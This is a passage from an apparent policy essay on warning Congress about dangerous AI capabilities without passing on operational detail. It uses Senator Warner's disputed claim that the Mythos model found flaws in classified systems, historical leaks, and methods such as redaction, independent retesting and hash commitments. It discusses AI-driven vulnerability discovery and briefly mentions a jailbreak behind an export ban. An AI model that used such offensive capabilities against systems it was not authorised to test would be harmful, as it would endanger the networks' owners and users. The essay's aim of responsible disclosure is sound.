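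### Senator Warner's remark

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, gave the public a second-hand account of a much more sensitive test. The Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists the hearing as an open session, webcast live. The four witnesses came from an industry association, two think tanks and a research institute, and nobody from an intelligence agency was there to correct any errors in Warner's account.

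Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks, and that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him this. He wanted the government to require tests of powerful models before their release, and wasn't attacking Anthropic. The longest version of the remark, in Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, includes "thank God it was Anthropic" and a warning that the next company might have "a less ethical CEO". Its exact wording may not be reliable, because Virtual Uncle, a newsletter, also credits Warner with a comparison to encryption that *The Economist* made. But The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes his purpose the same way.

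Warner didn't say that the NSA had authorised the test, what access the testers started with, or how many systems they tried, so listeners had little basis for judging his remark. Breaking into systems is much easier for a model that starts inside a classified network with expert help than for one that has to get in from the internet. It also matters whether Mythos took control of the systems or only found flaws in them. If testers tried ten systems and the model found a flaw in nine but could exploit only two, "broke into almost all" would be badly wrong, although nine vulnerable systems would still be a serious warning.

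*The Economist* quoted Warner accurately a few days later, and the quotation attracted little attention for about a week. Then people on social media turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. On 21 June, Lenta.ru ran the Russian headline *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* (2026) ("A neural network hacked the classified data of the US National Security Agency"), though its summary attributed the claim to Warner. The next day, Paganini's headline, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (2026), also stated the break-in as fact. The article wrongly placed Warner's remark at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, which made it sound like formal intelligence testimony, but later called the claims unverified.

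Some reporters linked the remark to the export controls that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market on 12 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* mistakenly gave the date of the hearing, 11 June, as the date of the test, and suggested that the result explained the ban a day later. But officials later attributed the ban to a narrow jailbreak, as Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) noted in August. The test may also have influenced them, but the dates are not evidence that it did.

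### The corrections

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said on 21 June that it had been a mistake to quote Warner without caveats. He thought the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Tom's Hardware reported this inference as fact. Joshi then posted that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. According to the post, Rudd did talk about hours instead of weeks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports the official's explanation that the agency's own testers had used Mythos to check the security of internal networks.

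An official told the Associated Press (AP) on 23 June that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, though this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carries the AP story, in which the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. But TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* later said that the NSA had "confirmed" the finding.

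The correction is probably closer to the truth than Warner's version, but it isn't well established either. It relies on unnamed officials, and Joshi and the Associated Press could have had the same source. The NSA also had a reason to play down weaknesses in its own networks. Accounts still conflict about whether the testers used real classified networks or copies of them. Virtual Uncle favours copies but names no source, while the official Joshi spoke to described internal networks.

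Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim. The same could happen in Congress. A senator who heard Warner in June but missed the correction might still believe that Mythos had taken over most of the government's secret networks when voting on an AI testing bill.

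### Whether Warner broke secrecy

The officials quoted in these reports said Warner had got it wrong, but none accused him of disclosing a secret. They may have been reluctant to confirm that the result was classified, or Rudd may have given him a version he was free to repeat. Officials can classify weaknesses in government systems, so the NSA's full findings were almost certainly classified. But outsiders don't know what Rudd told Warner or on what terms, so the remark should not be listed as a proven leak. Even if it was one, the Speech or Debate Clause would very probably have protected Warner from prosecution.

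Warner gave away no operational detail, since he named no system, flaw or method. A foreign intelligence service learned that many classified networks had weaknesses that a good model could find quickly, which might encourage it to try. It would still have to get into those networks and find the weaknesses itself, and the NSA could start fixing them as soon as the test ended.

The officials who corrected Warner's remark disclosed more than he had. According to Defense One, Joshi's source said the NSA's testers had used Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, and had since lost access to it. An adversary might find that at least as interesting as Warner's remark, because it suggests the agency had lost one of its better tools for finding its own weaknesses. The officials spoke anonymously, so it isn't clear whether anyone had approved the disclosure.

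### Danger and method compared

The table separates what each episode revealed about the existence of a danger or weapon from what it revealed about the method.

| Episode | Existence | Operational detail | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, 1943 | American submarines were escaping | Yes: depth charges exploded too shallow | Disputed claim of ten submarines lost |
| Truman's letter, 1943 | A secret explosive weapon | None | None known |
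| Briefings of leaders, 1944 | Kept secret | Kept secret, if the leaders had any | None |
| Johnson, 1949 | Work towards a hydrogen bomb | None | Truman's secret debate became public |
| Wheeler, 1953 | Already known | Yes, in pages that nobody found | Unknown |
| House AI briefings, 2026 | Subjects and general abilities | None reported | None known |
| Warner, 2026 | Weaknesses in classified networks | None | A false report of a breach |

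Two of the seven episodes exposed operational detail, and a Member was responsible for only one of them. This is mildly reassuring about Members, but much less so about storing attack code in Congress. Truman and Johnson had no method to disclose, and Warner may not have had one either. May knew a usable fact and told the press. The Joint Committee is better evidence that lawmakers can hold technical secrets, since it did so for three decades. But it had 18 members, a specialist staff and the power to classify its own papers, and no committee now working on AI has all three.

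Famous cases are also a poor sample because they leave out Members who kept technical secrets for years and Members who let something slip to a foreign agent without being discovered. The AI briefings happened only a few months ago, so it is too soon to know whether anything from them will leak.

The motives for these disclosures are more informative than their number. May wanted to reassure the public, Johnson wanted scientists to keep quiet, and Warner wanted mandatory testing. None of them seems to have been trying to expose a secret for its own sake. Tougher penalties for leaking might not have stopped them, because penalties don't deter people who don't realise that what they're saying is dangerous. The navy could have told May that its submarines were doing well without mentioning the depth charges.

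## Warning Congress without handing over operational detail

A committee can investigate a dangerous AI system without holding instructions for misusing it. The engineer could give Congress evidence that the attack worked and that managers knew about it. The attack code could stay with the company, a lawyer, an agency, or a national laboratory (a government-funded research centre, such as those that design nuclear weapons). If someone in Congress then carelessly shared the evidence, it would be of little use to an attacker. But members would have to rely on other people's accounts of the code, so they would need some way to check them.

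### Who already discloses dangers this way

Many security researchers who find a software flaw tell its maker privately and agree on a date for announcing it. CERT/CC, a centre that helps researchers and software makers do this, explains in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that the announcement typically omits critical details such as the proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack. In CERT/CC's view, users deserve to know about flaws in their products, but publishing too early exposes them to attack.

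*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) similarly advises people with dangerous knowledge to consider how much it would help good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. By that test, Congress should hear that managers ignored the engineer's report but shouldn't receive the attack code.

Neither group was writing about Congress, but it is easier to leave details out of a warning to a committee because the committee doesn't have to fix the flaw. Lawyers for Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko, for example, removed names or security details from Congress's copies of the disclosures.

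Congress is also used to receiving less than the complete documents. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees sharing classified information with other Members may provide the documents, a portion of them, a summary or a briefing. The pending AI whistleblower bill, as introduced, would protect a worker for "providing information regarding" a danger, so an engineer could qualify for protection without handing over the code.

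### Summaries, redactions and reading rooms

A written summary is the simplest method. The engineer could explain in two pages which model the company tested, how often the attack worked, who read the result and what they decided. But readers can't tell whether the writer exaggerated.

Anthropic had this problem when it announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the company had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of them were still unfixed, so the researchers withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Tom's Hardware objected, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, that the claim of thousands relied on just 198 manual reviews.

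The 198 cases that human reviewers checked were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent them the most severe findings first. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those cases. A random sample of that size would have put the true rate within about four or five percentage points, so the selection is a bigger problem than the sample size. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). That result supports the claim that most of the flaws were real, but not the severity ratings, and nobody reading the announcement in April could have known it. A summary for Congress should therefore state how many results someone else checked and how the writer chose them.

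Redaction leaves more of the original evidence in place. A committee can see the testers' words, the dates and the order of events, which makes it harder to misrepresent what happened. But the remaining text can reveal the redacted information. Deleting a product's name achieves little if the next sentence describes it as the most common controller in American water plants.

Alternatively, members or staff can read the whole file in a SCIF, or in a locked room if the file is unmarked, and leave without a copy. They may still remember short details, and they can't compare the file with what a witness says a month later unless they are allowed to keep notes in the room.

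### Asking an outsider to check the result

A committee could ask an independent expert to repeat the test and report only the result. If the company reported 12 successful attacks in 40 attempts, a national laboratory could run the code against a copy of the software and tell the committee that the attack had succeeded 11 times. The members would learn that the danger was real without receiving the code.

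A 2013 case in biology shows why such checks matter. Researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. Government scientists later tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence was cautious, but it also made it harder for others to find the researchers' mistake.

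The expert must be independent of both the company and any agency accused of ignoring the danger. That may be difficult if only the NSA can test the most capable models properly. Constantin reported that a British official confirmed the 2026 encryption discovery as "valid". His statement gave the public a second opinion without revealing the method, but the NSA had briefed his agency, and the public cannot know whether British experts repeated the work.

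A computer can do part of the expert's job of checking some technical claims. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes how Google used one after finding a way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption with fewer computing resources. Google consulted the US government, published its estimate of the resources needed, and kept the design secret. A program tested the secret design on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources the design used. Anyone could then check a proof that the program had run and produced the published result.

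The proof was only as reliable as the program behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof of an even better result. Google fixed the code, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. A committee shown such a proof would still need an expert to inspect the program. A program also cannot prove that a manager read a warning and ignored it, which is often what a committee most needs to know.

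### Using a hash to fix the evidence in place

An engineer who leaves a report with the company may worry that someone will rewrite it. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint produced from a file by a standard calculation, can expose such a change. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a modern method such as SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two different files with the same hash.

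The engineer could use one as follows:

1. Save the final report and make no further edits.
2. Have a computer generate a long random value, such as 64 random characters using the digits 0–9 and letters a–f, and add it to the file.
3. Run the file through SHA-3. The 512-bit version produces a hash of 128 characters.
4. Give only the hash to the committee, whose clerk records the date. A lawyer or another trusted keeper holds the file.
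5. If the committee or its expert later receives the file, run the same calculation again. If the two hashes match, the file is the one that existed on the recorded date.

The random value prevents outsiders from working out the contents by hashing guesses and looking for a match. Suppose the engineer hashes only the sentence "The model broke into product X in 12 of 40 attempts." An attacker who guessed the wording could try 1,000 product names with each of the 41 possible scores, or 41,000 sentences. A laptop could hash them in about a second, and the match would reveal both the product and the score. With the random value added, the attacker would have to try up to 2^256 values (roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros) for each sentence. A long report is harder to guess, but without the random value, someone who had obtained a copy could use the hash to confirm that it is genuine.

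Security researchers already use hashes to commit to claims they can't yet publish. Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and attack demonstrations, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected software maker. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 entries. At first, an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds its severity rating after reporting the flaw, and the project's name when the agreed period of secrecy ends.

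Each hashed document in the ledger can contain a hash of the attack code, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The engineer could similarly give the committee a report that includes the hash of a separate appendix. An agency could hold the appendix, and an expert could later use the hash to confirm that it hadn't changed, without the committee ever receiving the appendix.

A hash proves nothing about a file's contents, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledge "could be empty". The date is only as trustworthy as the person who recorded it. Anthropic takes the commitment dates in its ledger from its own records, and they can be earlier than the dates on which it computed or listed the hashes. The engineer should therefore give the hash to someone outside the company. Someone dishonest could also hash several contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned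 out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries visible in its ledger. If the keeper loses the file, no one can recover it from the hash.

### Four worked examples

The right combination of methods depends on the material. The table assumes that, in the first two examples, the company did the work for itself, without a government contract.

| Material | Lawful recipient | Room | What to withhold | What the committee could verify |
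|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test showing that a model helps with biological weapons | Any committee | Closed session, without phones | Prompts, answers, the organism and the steps involved | Test design, scores, dates and managers' decisions |
| Attack on unpatched software | Any committee for the evidence; the software's maker and a federal cyber agency for the code | Closed session, without phones | Code, prompts, the flaw and, until a fix exists, the product's name | The maker's receipt, a repeat test and, after the fix, more of the report |
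| Misconduct in a classified intelligence contract | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees by the legal procedure | SCIF | Intelligence sources, targets and technical details unrelated to the misconduct | Dates, signatures, payments and altered results |
| Model output that may be Restricted Data | The Energy Department for the output; a committee for the fact that someone reported it | A room the department approves for the output; closed session for the fact | Prompt, output, component and whether the output is correct | Date of the report, the department's response and the company's precautions |

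For the biological test, suppose that 12 of 30 volunteers (40%) succeed at a set of planning tasks with the model, and 4 of 30 others (13%) succeed using only a search engine. A statistician could tell the committee that chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 4% of such trials. Neither would need to read the volunteers' answers. They couldn't tell whether the tasks mattered for making a real weapon, but a biologist at a national laboratory could read the transcripts and give an opinion. The House intelligence committee would be a good recipient because its secrecy rule covers unclassified material from closed sessions.

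The software attack is the easiest case because much of the secrecy can be temporary. The committee can ask the maker to confirm that it received a working report, then ask for the product's name once customers have a fix, which may take a long time. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. The committee should set a date by which the maker must explain any delay, so that the company can't cite an unfixed flaw to stay silent indefinitely.

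In the classified example, suppose a contractor's staff deleted failed test runs before sending an intelligence agency a model's score. Two versions of the results table and the emails about them could prove this without revealing the intercepted messages the model was reading. The law requires the President to ensure that the intelligence committees learn of illegal intelligence activities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains. But a false test report may not count as an illegal intelligence activity, so the employee shouldn't assume that the agency will tell the committees.

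The employee also shouldn't write a supposedly unclassified summary alone, because an authorised official has to decide which facts are secret. They shouldn't compute a hash of the file and carry it out of the building either. The inspector general could record the hash on a classified system, and cleared committee staff could use it later to check that the file hasn't changed.

Output that may be Restricted Data needs the most caution. Even telling an uncleared aide that a model's answer about a nuclear weapon component was correct could reveal a secret, because it would show which of many public guesses was right. The company should ask the Energy Department how to deliver the transcript and what it may tell Congress. If the department agrees, the company could tell a committee that it reported a possible problem, and when. The committee could then ask whether the department has replied,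 whether the company has restricted the model in the meantime, and whether the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has made the required written determination.

### Telling only eight leaders

Another way to limit the risk is to give the full details to very few Members. The usual model is the Gang of Eight congressional leaders, but their formal role is narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that a 1980 law lets the President limit advance notice of a covert action to these eight in extraordinary circumstances. The law does not let an engineer or a company convene them. An engineer with unclassified material could approach them individually, but the leaders would have no special procedure for handling it.

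Senator Jay Rockefeller's experience in 2003 is the best-known evidence against relying on so small an audience. On 17 July, officials briefed Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, on a secret NSA programme that intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. Kalven (2006), in *CNN's Ensor suggested Rockefeller was disingenuous in criticism of administration briefings*, quotes his handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney from that day. Rockefeller wrote that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

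According to the Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*, Rockefeller wrote the letter by hand because he couldn't tell even a typist about the programme. In it, he also said he planned to keep a copy in a secure place (UPI, 2005). He released the letter in December 2005, after the press revealed the programme. Tom Daschle, a former Senate Democratic leader, attended similar briefings in 2002 and 2004, and officials forbade him to take notes or bring staff. He told Newsweek, "You don't even know what questions to ask."

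Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, was unconvinced. He said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that senators had "significant tools" to influence the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness" wasn't one of them. He recalled Rockefeller supporting the programme at their briefings. Cheney later said that nobody in the meetings had objected and that Rockefeller had needed to ask Cheney's office for a copy of the letter, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*.

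Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have done more, such as raising his doubts with the other Members who knew. The people at these meetings remember them differently, so it is hard to establish what he did say. In March 2004 the White House briefed the Gang of Eight on a legal dispute over the programme. The White House Counsel, Alberto Gonzales, later said the leaders had agreed that the programme should continue, but Rockefeller, Daschle and Nancy Pelosi denied there had been a consensus. An agreed written record of the meeting would have protected both sides.

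But Rockefeller's complaint about expert help is convincing, because the executive also let too few experts review the programme. Until May 2003, a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions supporting it, and even his supervisor didn't know about the programme. When other lawyers gained access, they found serious factual and legal flaws in his work. A senator without a lawyer had little chance of finding those flaws.

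Supporters of these restricted briefings reply that leaders can complain to the President or cut a programme's funding, according to the Congressional Research Service. But to cut funding, they would need votes from colleagues who might not know the programme exists. Congress partly addressed this in 2010. Within 180 days of limiting notice of a covert action, the President must now either give all members of the intelligence committees access or send them reasons for continuing to restrict it. A committee that agrees to keep an AI warning among a few leaders could set a much shorter deadline, especially if the model is already in use.

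Rockefeller's main problem was that he had nobody to help him judge what he had heard. Briefing a whole committee and its technical staff without describing the attack method would usually be better than telling eight leaders everything and forbidding them to discuss it. Briefing only the leaders makes more sense for a few days, such as while a software maker prepares an emergency fix. Even then, each leader should have at least one technical adviser.

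### Who chooses what to leave out

Partial disclosure lets whoever edits the file decide what Congress sees. A company can withhold an embarrassing email by calling it "operational detail", and an engineer can leave out a later test that showed the danger was smaller. The best protection is to let each side comment on the other's version. The company would have a reason to point out the missing test, and the engineer the missing email. An expert chosen by the committee could then settle disputes by reading the full file.

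This works less well when the company is the only source, because perhaps nobody outside the company knows what is missing. The committee could ask for a complete list of tests and their dates before asking about any result. It could then notice a gap without learning how the attacks worked.

Even an honest summary can help attackers by revealing that a method exists. Gidney (2026), who helped produce Google's secret design, makes this objection in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Two months after Google announced its result, a French researcher published a design that needed similar resources, having worked out the main ideas from the group's earlier papers. Gidney argues that when someone announces a secret solution, people are drawn to the problem, they know an answer exists, and spies know whom to target. He now thinks Google's group should have published its work.

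His argument is strong for research that others can easily repeat, but publishing attack code that works against unfixed software would help attackers immediately. His warning about hints still matters, and AI makes it more pressing. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on one operating system for less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. An attacker with a comparable model who learned that a particular product had a serious flaw might find it without seeing the engineer's code. The product's name may therefore need as much protection as the code until a fix is available. The committee doesn't need the name to question the managers who ignored the report.
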